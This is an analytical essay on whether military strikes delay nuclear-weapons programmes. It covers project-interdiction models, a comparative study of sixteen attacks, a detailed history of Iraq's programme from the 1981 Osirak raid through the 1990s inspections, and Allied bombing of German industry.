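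Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, applied this method to an imaginary state's project to make its first few nuclear weapons. They estimated the time, staff and money each step needs, at a normal pace and at a faster, more expensive one. The state could also choose between technologies, some quicker but costlier. They then calculated the earliest date the state could finish, for two levels of resources.

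The same five researchers then added an attacker. In the model that Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, describe, "interdicting" a step means making it take longer, whether by bombing, sabotage or an embargo on parts. The attacker has a limited budget and moves first. The programme's managers see which steps it has hit and then do whatever gets them to the finish soonest. They can reschedule, pay to speed up other steps or change route. The attacker, knowing this, picks the steps that leave even their best reply as late as possible:

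latest finish = max over A of [ min over r and e of T(A, r, e) ]

Here A is the set of steps the attacker delays, r is the route the managers choose, e is their spending on speed, and T is the resulting completion date. The delay is T minus the best date the managers could have reached without an attack.

The "min" part of the calculation accounts for the critics' main point, that the target adapts. According to Brown and colleagues, the first model of this kind, from 1994, left out both the extra spending and the change of route. Such a model will tend to overstate what an attacker can gain.

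Attacking a step off the critical path can delay a project more than attacking one on it. Military planners who saw the problem typically assumed that the best targets lay on the path. In a small example, attacking any step on the critical path delays the project by two weeks. Attacking a longer step off the path sets that step back six weeks, and because it has two weeks of slack, the project is delayed by four.

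In the main case, the imaginary state takes 260 weeks, about five years, if nobody interferes. If an attacker delays the best two steps to target without the managers noticing, it takes 356 weeks. If the managers know exactly which steps the attacker will hit and can rearrange everything else, it takes 348 weeks, so adapting recovers only 8 of the 96 weeks lost.

Adapting helps so little because every route open to the imaginary state includes the same bottleneck, a step that is slow to replace. Every leading attack plan the calculation found had this step among its targets, so the state cannot avoid the damage by switching routes.

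Further attacks add less delay. With the smaller of two budgets, the programme finishes at 316 weeks after one attack, about 350 after two and 368 after four. The last figure is approximate because the calculation stops when it is close to the best answer. Extra money also helps the programme only modestly. After two attacks, an additional $100 million saves it about ten weeks.

A ready supply of fissile material matters more. If the state could buy the material instead of making it, it would finish in 208 weeks, and the best two attacks would delay it by 36 weeks instead of 88. A great deal of other work would remain, but the attacker would have lost its most valuable targets.

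### An invented timetable

A much simpler programme, with invented numbers, helps show where such differences come from. Engineers need 24 months to build a plant, which then takes 12 months to produce enough material for one weapon. Designers work in parallel and need 30 months. Assembly takes 6 months and cannot start until both the material and the design are ready. The design is ready in month 30 and the material in month 36, so the design has 6 months of slack and the first weapon is finished in month 42.

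| What happens | Material ready (month) | First weapon (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 36 | 42 | – |
| Designers lose 5 months | 36 | 42 | 0 |
| Attack destroys the plant in month 20; engineers rebuild it | 56 | 62 | 20 |
| Same attack; rebuilding is impossible, and the state begins a 54-month second route | 74 | 80 | 38 |
| Same attack; the second route has been running since month 0 | 54 | 60 | 18 |
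| Attack destroys the plant and the stock in month 34 | 70 | 76 | 34 |
| Same date; the stock survives and a spare plant works at quarter speed | 42 | 48 | 6 |

Losing five months does not delay the weapon, because the designers still finish in month 35, a month before the material is ready. Losing ten months would delay it by four.

Destroying the plant in month 20 sets the programme back by the 20 months it has spent on construction. If extra money let the engineers rebuild in 18 months instead of 24, the delay would fall to 14 months. The attack also gives the designers more slack. The material will now arrive in month 56, so they can lose up to 26 months before they delay the programme further, and a follow-up attack on the design team will probably gain the attacker nothing.

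The next two rows describe the same attack on the same building, but the delay is 38 months in one and 18 in the other because of a decision the state made 20 months before the attack. Hitting only the second route would not have delayed the first weapon, since the first route was going to finish sooner. If the attacker destroys the plant and also sets the second route back by 12 months, the first weapon appears in month 72, a delay of 30 months, although the two attacks made separately would have caused delays of 18 months and zero.

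In *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2026) find a similar effect in projects with only one route. They group steps that depend on the same supplier or team, so that a single disruption slows all of them. In their example, the project normally takes 13 units of time. Disrupting any one of three groups adds 2 units, but disrupting the most damaging pair adds 5, one more than the two separate delays combined. Their real case is the Boeing 787, where shortages of shared parts, especially fasteners, held up many assembly steps at once and contributed to years of delay. An embargo or the loss of a specialist team could affect a weapons programme in the same way. Bombing one building is less likely to do so, unless that building supplies several others.

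By month 34 the plant in the invented programme has run for ten months and made ten-twelfths of the material. If the attack destroys that stock as well, the state has to start again and finishes in month 76. If workers have moved the stock elsewhere, the state needs only the equivalent of two more months of normal production, which the spare plant can make in eight months.

The surviving stock and the spare plant shorten the delay far more together than either does alone. With both, the state would finish in month 48. With only the stock, it would have to spend 24 months rebuilding before it could make the last sixth of the material, and would finish in month 66. With only the spare plant, it would finish in about month 69, assuming it also rebuilt the main plant and ran both. An analyst who assesses the stock and the spare plant separately could therefore be wrong by a year and a half or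 more.

Waiting to strike may also lengthen or shorten the delay to the programme, depending on what survives. Striking in month 34 instead of month 20 raises the delay from 20 months to 34 if the strike destroys the stock along with the plant, but cuts it to 6 months if the stock and a spare plant survive.

### What the models assume

Brown and colleagues chose the delay that each attack causes in their model, and they call their assumptions modest. Their 34% increase, from 260 weeks to 348, is therefore not an estimate for any real country. The finding about shared steps is more reliable because it depends less on the exact numbers.

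They also assume that every attack takes place before the project begins, though they explain how to relax this. Destroying a finished plant, for example, would mean restarting a completed step. They allow only one round of attacks. An attacker that holds some attacks back until it sees the response should do at least as well, so in this respect the model understates what an attacker can achieve.

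The answer can be hard to compute. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, had already set out a general version of the problem that fits any project. The attacker's problem is fairly easy if the programme has only one route and can't pay to go faster. If the programme can choose among routes, even working out how much a given attack would gain is hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Still, an ordinary personal computer solved the nuclear case in less than twenty minutes, and a real attacker is surely limited more by a lack of information than by computing power.

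An outsider rarely knows the timetable. Suppose the designers in the invented programme are running late and will not finish until month 50, so the first weapon would appear in month 56 without an attack. Destroying the plant in month 20 still pushes the first weapon to month 62, but the delay is now 6 months instead of 20. The damage looks the same to the attacker in both cases, so the attacker may never learn which delay the strike caused.

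*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (2013) allows for some of this uncertainty by making the length of each step random. It compares an attacker who commits to a plan at the start with one who decides as the project unfolds, and it includes versions in which attacks can have uncertain results and the programme can spend money to catch up. To keep the mathematics manageable, the model treats steps as "memoryless", meaning that the time a step still needs does not depend on how long it has already taken. This assumption suits a research problem that might be solved tomorrow or in five years, but it suits construction badly, because a reactor is closer to completion after five years of building than after five months.

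The biggest omission in these models is how leaders react to an attack. Managers are assumed to want the weapon as soon as possible and to use their budget in the best way already, so an attack can never make them finish earlier. To represent the critics' strong claim of acceleration, a model would have to let the attack raise the budget, and a timetable gives no basis for estimating by how much. The models include abandonment only when the programme can no longer afford to finish. They leave out governments that lose interest or become afraid.

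### Sixteen attacks compared

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and asked whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They looked separately at attacks in peacetime and attacks during an ongoing war.

They found that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, though the effect was "rather modest". The wartime attacks achieved less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the critical sites were. Overall, strikes were more effective than sceptics say but less effective than advocates claim.

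The wartime failures are mostly evidence about aim and intelligence, and are weak evidence of what happens when an attacker destroys the right building. Some of the causes may also be out of date. Many of the American bombs dropped on Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 missed their targets, and Fuhrmann notes that most of these were unguided. But better bombs do not help an attacker who does not know a site exists, which was also a problem in 1991. In addition, not every wartime attack was meant to stop a country from building a nuclear weapon. Iraq's raids on the Bushehr power plant in Iran were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

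Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a weapon. This seems to contradict the common advice from supporters of strikes to wait until a reactor is nearly finished. The finding and the advice may both be right. In month 20 of the invented timetable, the plant is almost complete but the programme is still 22 months from a weapon and has no stock to save, so a strike then would be consistent with both.

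Early strikes are the most likely to work but also the most likely to be condemned, because force is hardest to justify under international law when the danger is distant. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox. Early strikes are also the hardest to evaluate afterwards, because a programme that was still years from a weapon might have stalled without being attacked.

The authors doubted that their findings would apply to Iran, which lacked many of the conditions behind past successes. Writing separately before the attacks of 2025, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy to curtail the programme significantly, compared with one each in Iraq and Syria. He thought success was possible but much less likely.

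The sixteen attacks are a small sample, and they are not independent. Attackers returned to the same plants, and the attacks up to 2007 on states without nuclear weapons hit the programmes of only four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. With so few cases, one disputed judgement can change the result. Kreps and Fuhrmann's finding that peacetime attacks caused a modest delay depends partly on how one reads the Osirak raid, which Betts thinks caused no delay.

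### How attackers choose their targets

Attackers do not pick programmes at random, and this distorts any comparison between states that suffered strikes and states that did not. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other state might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

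Past wars and the target's form of government both affect how threatened a state feels. Every strike that Fuhrmann counts against a state without nuclear weapons targeted an undemocratic one, although several democracies also worked on a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, even though Algeria may have wanted weapons, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war with each other.

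If attackers strike the states they fear most, those states may be unusually determined and rebuild where a less committed government would give up. The record would then understate the effect of a strike on an average programme. If attackers instead prefer vulnerable targets, as they perhaps did in Iraq and Syria, the record would overstate it. The two biases might cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do, and four target countries are probably too few to measure either.

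India and the United States each prepared an attack and then drew back. India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because, in one official's words, "the international community would condemn us". George W. Bush feared "severe blowback" if the United States bombed Syria's reactor. These cases fit poorly with the statistical finding that concern about condemnation has no clear overall effect on decisions to attack, but such concern can still tip a close decision, and the Syrian case falls outside the period the finding covers.

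If Pakistan escaped attack for diplomatic reasons unrelated to how vulnerable or advanced its programme was, its history gives some idea of how a threatening programme develops when nobody bombs it, and so offers a roughly fair comparison with programmes that were bombed. Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons, but one country's history cannot show whether a raid on Kahuta would have delayed the programme by two years or ten.

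### Four questions that divide the views

The three views disagree mainly because they answer four questions differently.

1. *What would have happened without the strike?* Supporters usually assume that the programme was on its way to a bomb and would have kept to schedule. Braut-Hegghammer disputes this for Iraq. For those who reason from timetables, it also matters whether the plant was what was holding the programme up, since another step may already have been running later.

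2. *Can the state replace or bypass what it lost?* Lasting delay requires that rebuilding be slow and other routes slower still. Critics expect another route to be open. An open route helps very little if it passes through the same bottleneck, and a great deal if the state began work on it years ago.

3. *Do the material and the knowledge survive?* Surviving stock can turn a delay of years into one of months, but only if the state still has some means of finishing the job. Surviving knowledge helps most when the state rebuilds the same kind of plant.

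4. *What follows the strike?* Leaders may spend more, hide the work or lose interest, and the attacker may return or find that it can no longer see what to bomb. No timetable drawn up before the attack can settle which of these will happen, and supporters and critics of strikes disagree about it more than about anything the bombs do to the plant.

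## Iraq from the 1981 reactor strike to the inspections of the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, foreign inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme and read many of its records, so historians know far more about the aftermath of the Osirak raid than about that of the raid on Al Kibar. They still disagree about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, mainly because the answer depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

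### The reactor and the people watching it

Iraq began negotiating with France around the end of 1974. It wanted a gas-graphite reactor, the type Syria later built. According to Reiter, the reactor Iraq wanted could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water. Reactors of this kind have few neutrons to spare for turning uranium into plutonium. Italy supplied laboratories at the same site, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. These included shielded "hot cells" where Iraq could have separated plutonium from irradiated uranium.

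The fuel itself was a danger, because France had agreed to supply weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%. In the late 1970s French engineers developed a replacement called Caramel, eventually enriched to 7%, and France tried to substitute it. Iraq refused, and Caramel was not yet on the market, so in 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of the original fuel. Six months after the raid, France decided to supply only Caramel to any rebuilt reactor. It might have done so without the raid, since François Mitterrand, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president a month earlier.

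French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports, and the agreement gave them access until 1989. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks and would probably have installed cameras. According to USC Dornsife, France had also pledged to shut the reactor down if it detected any weapons work. American documents released in 2021 suggest that the European builders had secretly contained Iraq's ambitions before the raid (The Independent, *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions*, 2021).

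Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and others argued that Iraq could evade these controls by blocking inspections on a pretext or making plutonium between visits. Richter testified to American senators less than two weeks after the raid, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981) includes the IAEA's comments on his testimony. Iraq had in fact kept inspectors out for a few months after Iran bombed the site in September 1980, saying the building was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

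### How much plutonium, and how soon

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made vary tenfold. The table shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 5 kg at each estimated rate. Reiter gives 5 kg as the requirement for the most sophisticated design, so a crude first weapon would have taken longer.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, using spare positions in the core | 1 kg | 5 years |
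| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| CIA, with a blanket of uranium around the core | up to 10 kg | 6 months |

The two CIA figures in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) show that much of this range depends on how boldly Iraq would have cheated. Putting natural uranium into empty positions in the core would have been slow. A blanket would have been much faster, but the CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could build one without the IAEA or the French noticing. The blanket would also have required about six loads of French fuel instead of the usual three or four.

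Even the slow method would have been hard to hide. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. Iraq would also have had to falsify the operating records. Estimates of the reactor's output that assume no inspectors therefore reveal little about how much plutonium Iraq could have made undetected.

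### Iraq's programme before the raid

Saddam Hussein chaired Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission from 1973 to 1979. In September 1975 he publicly called the purchase from France "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In the second half of 1979, Iraqi scientists estimated how much plutonium Osirak could make. Iraq later admitted making this estimate to inspectors but continued to deny that it had meant to produce any plutonium, according to Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

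The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, part of a 2004 report by the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, lists a purchase of yellowcake from Niger in March 1981, three months before the raid. Iraq did not report the purchase to the IAEA. Osirak could not run on natural uranium, so Iraq wanted the yellowcake for something else. It could have turned the uranium into targets for making plutonium or into feed for an enrichment plant. The purchase may also have been innocent, because Iraq was discussing an Italian power reactor designed to run on natural uranium.

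Iraq was poorly organised to pursue whatever nuclear ambitions its leaders had. Jafar Dhia Jafar, its leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed several of the scientists, describes the effort to develop a weapons capability in these years as "both directionless and disorganized". The CIA judged that the whole nuclear programme was still rudimentary a few months before the raid.

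The scientists' accounts should be read with care. Imad Khadduri, who wrote that the weapons programme began only after the raid, published his memoir in 2004, the year after the United States invaded Iraq over its supposed weapons. Khidhir Hamza described a much more menacing early programme, but Albright, who had written an article with him, later concluded that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Together with the documents, these accounts suggest that Saddam wanted the option of a bomb well before 1981 but had not yet given anyone the means to build one.

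### The secret programme

The raid destroyed the reactor vessel and the control room above ground but did little or no damage to many of the parts below. The CIA thought France could rebuild Osirak in one to three years, but France never did, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. An estimate of the delay based on the physical damage would have been far too short, because losing the supplier set the reactor back more than the repairs would have.

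Saddam released Jafar in September 1981 and told him Iraq must recover from the bombing and build a weapon in secret. In a 2010 article quoted by the New Statesman, Braut-Hegghammer dates the clandestine weapons programme to that month. It had its own organisation, staff and funding and "a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein". Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided in late 1981 to pursue enrichment. The Iraq Survey Group dates the office that did the work to January 1982. The group also says Iraq had formally begun pursuing enrichment soon after the war with Iran started, which would mean the raid was not the only reason for the effort.

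Iraq at first kept pursuing plutonium after the strike. After failing to buy a replacement for Osirak, it started a secret project to build a heavy-water reactor of about the same power. Its engineers planned to reuse pumps and heat exchangers from the ruins. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the work on heavy water never got beyond reading the literature and preliminary laboratory measurements. By the late 1980s Iraq had put its effort into uranium instead.

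Jafar's team chose electromagnetic separation as its main method. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238. Collectors catch the two streams separately. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology. The equipment was large and had few moving parts, which suited a country with inexperienced engineers, and much of it was not subject to export controls. But the method was expensive, needed a lot of labour and wasted uranium.

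Iraq also worked on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. It intended to feed the partly enriched uranium into its electromagnetic machines. Hamza said the barrier clogged in a crucial test, and Iraq cut back the work in 1987. The diffusion team then turned to centrifuges, which Iraqi planners had considered too difficult in 1981. The team made slow progress until August 1988, when German engineers began bringing it secret designs, and later components.

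For years the programme remained mostly research. Iraq did not sign a contract for its first electromagnetic production plant, at Tarmiya, until 1987. It began planning a weapon that year, and in August 1988 it started building a site at Al Athir to design and assemble one. It aimed to have its first bomb by the summer of 1991.

### From 400 people to 7,000

Writers who think the raid backfired often cite figures for the programme's growth. In Reiter's version, it grew after the attack from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The encyclopedia article *Operation Opera* quotes a likely source for these figures, a programme member speaking from memory: "When they bombed it out we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment".

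The starting figure and the final number of people are both plausible. The Iraq Survey Group says that the enrichment office had no more than several hundred staff in 1982 and that the nuclear programme had several thousand by early 1991. According to Albright, the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, though only a few hundred of these would have been key people. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes a lower figure of 5,000 from the journalist Bob Woodward, for a project code-named PC-3. Iraq adopted that name only in January 1989, so his figure can't apply to the years just after the raid.

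The $10 billion figure is harder to confirm. Albright puts the cost of the enrichment programme at more than $1 billion. This is a minimum and excludes work on the weapon itself, but it is still far below $10 billion.

The figures are most misleading about timing, because the seventeenfold increase in staff was not Saddam's immediate response to the bombing. He first set up a fairly small research office, and most of the expansion came six or more years later. By then the war with Iran was ending, his son-in-law Hussein Kamel was taking control of the programme, and the scientists expected to have enriched uranium within a few years. The raid probably explains why the office existed, but it explains much less of the later expansion.

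### Iraq without the raid

If Osirak had started up at the beginning of 1982 and Iraq had made plutonium there undetected, it would have had 5 kg by the middle of 1984 at the rate given by its own scientists, or by the end of 1986 at the CIA's lower rate. On the enrichment route it took instead, Iraq was unlikely to have enough uranium for a bomb before 1993 unless it used the fuel it already had or bought material abroad. On these assumptions, the raid gained Israel between six and nine years, close to Ford's estimate of at least five to ten.

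Israeli specialists made a similar argument after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* (1990) reported that they were convinced Iraq would by then have had enough plutonium for weapons without the raid. Their arithmetic works even at the CIA's lower rate of 1 kg a year, which gives 8 kg over eight years. Their argument is weaker in assuming that Iraq could have produced plutonium for years with French technicians present.

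If the French had noticed, they would probably have cut off the fuel. Osirak would then have stood idle, and Iraq would have had to give up or continue in secret. Reiter accepts that successful inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to a secret programme, but he thinks this would probably have happened later than it did. If Iraq had turned to enrichment in 1985, for example, and worked at the same pace as it did after the raid, it would have had enough uranium for a bomb in about 1997. In that case, the raid brought the date forward by four years, to 1993.

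Jafar provides the best evidence for this second version. He told inspectors that the attack was a good catalyst for the enrichment programme, which could not have gone ahead without it. He was in a position to know what had won Saddam's approval, but he had an obvious interest in blaming Israel. In a captured Iraqi record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981), Saddam explains privately why he wanted nuclear weapons. The record is probably a better guide to his motives than his speeches, but he was speaking in October 1981, so it can't show how determined he had been before the raid. Inspectors' findings are strongest on what Iraq built after the raid.

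Reiter adds that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists had not yet worked out how to design one. This argument treats the design schedule as fixed, and it probably was not. Iraq told inspectors that it decided in 1988 to build a weapon because it expected to have enriched uranium within a few years. If its leaders timed the design work to fit the supply of material, having plutonium in the mid-1980s would have led them to start designing earlier.

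Had Israel not bombed Osirak, the French would probably have noticed any attempt to use the reactor for weapons, at least until their guaranteed access ended in 1989. It is much less clear what Iraq would have done after that. It might have expelled foreign staff during the Kuwait crisis and used whatever material it had. A working reactor would also have needed regular fuel deliveries, and unless France had switched to low-enriched Caramel fuel, Iraq could have built up a larger stock of weapons-grade uranium. Preventing those deliveries may have been the raid's most valuable effect.

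### A slower route and a stronger programme

Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the raid had both effects concerns two different things, though it may look like a compromise between Ford and Reiter. Iraq lost a reactor that France had almost finished, but the people who took up enrichment had an order to produce material for a weapon and a budget to do it, both of which the earlier scientists had lacked. They worked without foreign technicians and could try several methods at once, so the failure of diffusion did not stop them.

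The balance between the two effects depends on whether Iraq could have used the faster route despite the French presence. If it could, Iraq lost a great deal in June 1981, but otherwise it lost very little and gained a programme.

She also writes that Iraq "stood on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the raid. This is fair, but the raid was only part of the reason. The enrichment plants that Iraq built in response to the attack were still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb. Iraq's fastest potential route to a bomb in 1991 was to use reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. The CIA had written in 1983 that the raid eliminated the option of diverting highly enriched fuel until Iraq rebuilt the reactor, but the 12 kg from France was still in the country.

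The CIA had also lost track of the programme. Eighteen months after the enrichment office opened, CIA analysts still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". They thought Iraq's only realistic way to get bomb material by the early 1990s was to build another reactor. Among enrichment methods, they were mainly interested in lasers, which Jafar did not take very seriously. After the raid Saddam publicly appealed for help in getting nuclear weapons for the Arabs, and the CIA thought this had made his Western suppliers more wary. Later in the decade, German and Yugoslav firms nevertheless sold Iraq some of what it needed.

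### How close Iraq was in January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and its leaders ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months. Scientists were to extract the highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and enrich some of it further in a small set of centrifuges. By mid-January 1991 they were several months behind schedule. The table is based on Albright's account of each route.

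| Route | Progress by January 1991 | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted reactor fuel | Extraction planned; weapon design incomplete | One crude device in summer 1991 at the earliest, perhaps the end of the year |
| Electromagnetic separation | Machines at Tarmiya broke down often; virtually no highly enriched uranium made | First 15 kg not before 1992 with partly enriched feed, or mid-1993 with natural uranium; probably a year or two later |
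| Centrifuges | A few test machines | Plant making 10 kg a year planned for 1994 |
| Diffusion | Project cancelled in 1989 | None |
| Plutonium | Reactor existed only on paper | None |

None of these dates is for a usable missile warhead, because the design nearing completion was about 120 cm across and Iraq's Al Hussein missile needed one of 70 to 80 cm. The crash programme would also have left Iraq with little or no material for a second bomb. Even one bomb would have been dangerous, because Iraq was at war with a coalition that knew nothing about the plan. Inspectors learned of it only in 1995.

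### What the air campaign hit and missed

Coalition aircraft did far more damage in 1991 than Israel had in 1981. They devastated many buildings at Tuwaitha and largely destroyed the electromagnetic plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. They also bombed the yellowcake plant at Al Qaim and the plant near Mosul that prepared uranium for enrichment. The crash programme stopped when the bombing began.

Coalition forces did not attack the centrifuge research centre at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, or the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat, because they had not found either. They damaged Al Athir, but outsiders learned only after the war that Iraq had meant to assemble bombs there. The electromagnetic enrichment programme was the "biggest shock" of the post-war inspections, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, and pilots had wrecked much of it before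 their governments understood its purpose.

The campaign only partly supports Kreps and Fuhrmann's point that wartime attackers often don't know where to aim. The centrifuge sites fit it, but the electromagnetic plants do not, because a long air war against a country's industry can also hit secret plants by chance. A limited raid on known nuclear sites would probably have missed more.

Without the inspections that followed the bombing, Iraq would have kept its reactor fuel, its German centrifuge designs and almost all its specialists. Albright reports that Iraq is believed to have tried to revive part of its weapons programme in the months after the war, until inspectors stopped the attempt in May 1991. Iraq denies this, and the information is sketchy, but if the report is right, some of the work survived the bombing and ended only when inspectors arrived.

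### What inspectors found and destroyed

In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up nuclear weapons and the means of making them. An IAEA Action Team and a UN commission could now search for undeclared sites, which the inspectors at Osirak had not been able to do. Iraq hid most of the programme at first. At the end of May, Kamel ordered officials to collect any documents and equipment that would prove Iraq had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they moved them to other sites.

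Inspectors seized parts of the electromagnetic machines in June and July. On 7 July the Iraqi foreign minister wrote to the UN that it would be "appropriate to give an account" of its "peaceful nuclear programme", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Iraqi workers then dug up large quantities of equipment and handed it over for destruction. In September inspectors seized documents about the weapon design, and Iraq admitted the purpose of the Al Athir site. The IAEA destroyed the site between April and June 1992. It also closed a uranium mine, and the highly enriched reactor fuel left the country.

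The centrifuge programme took longer to uncover. Iraq admitted to a small research project but placed it at Tuwaitha, not at Rashdiya. After Kamel fled the country in August 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, which four years of unusually intrusive inspection had failed to find. The inspectors had still made it very hard for Iraq to use what it was hiding, because a centrifuge plant is much harder to conceal than a store of steel.

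A large stock of natural uranium stayed in Iraq. About 600 tons of yellowcake did not reach Montreal until July 2008, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011). As with Syria's fuel rods, the material was of little use for a bomb once Iraq had lost the plants to process it.

### What ended the programme

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. He kept many of the scientists together in military industry, where some used related skills on lasers and electric guns. At least two men hid documents and parts, hoping to resume their work. But the specialists' expertise decayed, as one would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge.

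Bombing destroyed most of the large plants, and without it inspectors would have faced a richer country with much more to hide. Inspectors removed the fuel, found the centrifuge work and made rebuilding risky. Sanctions cut Iraq's income and gave Saddam a reason to cooperate. The Iraq Survey Group judged that he cared more about ending sanctions than about any weapon, but senior Iraqis assumed that he would restart the programme once sanctions ended. In 1993 the CIA estimated that Iraq could make enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if both inspections and sanctions stopped.

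The contrast with 1981 suggests that what follows the bombing matters a great deal. Iraq had an enrichment office within about seven months of the Osirak raid, but it had no nuclear weapons programme for twelve years after the much heavier bombing of 1991, which was followed by inspections and sanctions. The comparison is imperfect, because in 1981 Iraq could still import technology freely and had not lost a war. Iraq accepted inspections in 1991 after a military defeat, so inspection was not a peaceful alternative to force. After the Osirak raid, by contrast, the Security Council condemned Israel and said that Iraq should receive compensation, according to a National Security Archive briefing republished in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq’s Osirak 1981*.

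The American and British strikes of December 1998 came more than seven years after Iraq's nuclear programme ended. They hit a plant housing machine tools suitable for making centrifuges, so they might have slowed a future attempt to restart the programme. Since the Survey Group found no such attempt before the 2003 invasion, there is no good evidence that the strikes delayed anything. Monitoring also stopped in December 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq. In October 2002 Albright wrote that their absence raised deep concern that Iraq was "making steady progress toward nuclear weapons". Iraq was making no such progress, but Albright had no reliable way to find out without inspectors in the country.

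## German war industry and heavy water, 1943 to 1945

Israel bombed Osirak once, and Iraq then had almost ten years to look for another route. In the Second World War the Allies could bomb a German factory again within weeks, and after the surrender investigators used the factories' records to see how quickly they had recovered. The German cases are therefore a good test of whether a state can replace or bypass what it loses, although only one of the four below concerns nuclear material.

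Most of the industrial figures come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The Survey was an official American inquiry whose staff followed the armies into Germany, examined several hundred plants and cities, and questioned most of the surviving leaders. It finished this summary less than five months after Germany surrendered. Historians have argued for decades about whether the bombing was worthwhile, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* notes. Later accounts of the rocket programme also differ from the Survey's.

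### Ball bearings

Aircraft, tanks and most other machines with turning parts need bearings. In 1943 about half of Germany's bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt, so Allied planners thought they had found a bottleneck.

On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt. The town's output of ball bearings in September was 35% of its level before the raid. If plants elsewhere kept working as before, Germany lost about a third of its supply of bearings. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but German fighters and guns brought down 62 of the 228 bombers. The Americans could not keep losing a quarter of their force on each raid, and they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

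German officials used the pause to give one man the power to requisition whatever workers and materials he needed, and he spread production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing. In the meantime, manufacturers drew on substantial stocks, and Germany bought some bearings from neutral Sweden. The bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machine tools inside, most of which survived. Despite further raids, production had returned to its old level by the autumn of 1944.

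The Survey found "no evidence" that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. Many years later, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, called the attacks on bearing and aircraft factories "sadly useless" in Outlook India.

"No measurable effect" does not rule out a loss, because a loss can be hard to detect when output is growing quickly. German arms output roughly tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942. German factories built 14,000 tanks and related vehicles, for example, between October 1943 and July 1944, while the Allies were attacking some of the plants. The Survey compared this with the production schedules and concluded that the attacks had reduced output by several hundred vehicles. Its summary includes no such estimate for bearings.

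Production could grow under attack because the country had not fully mobilised its economy. Many factories ran only one shift a day, and Germany had plenty of spare machines to replace damaged ones.

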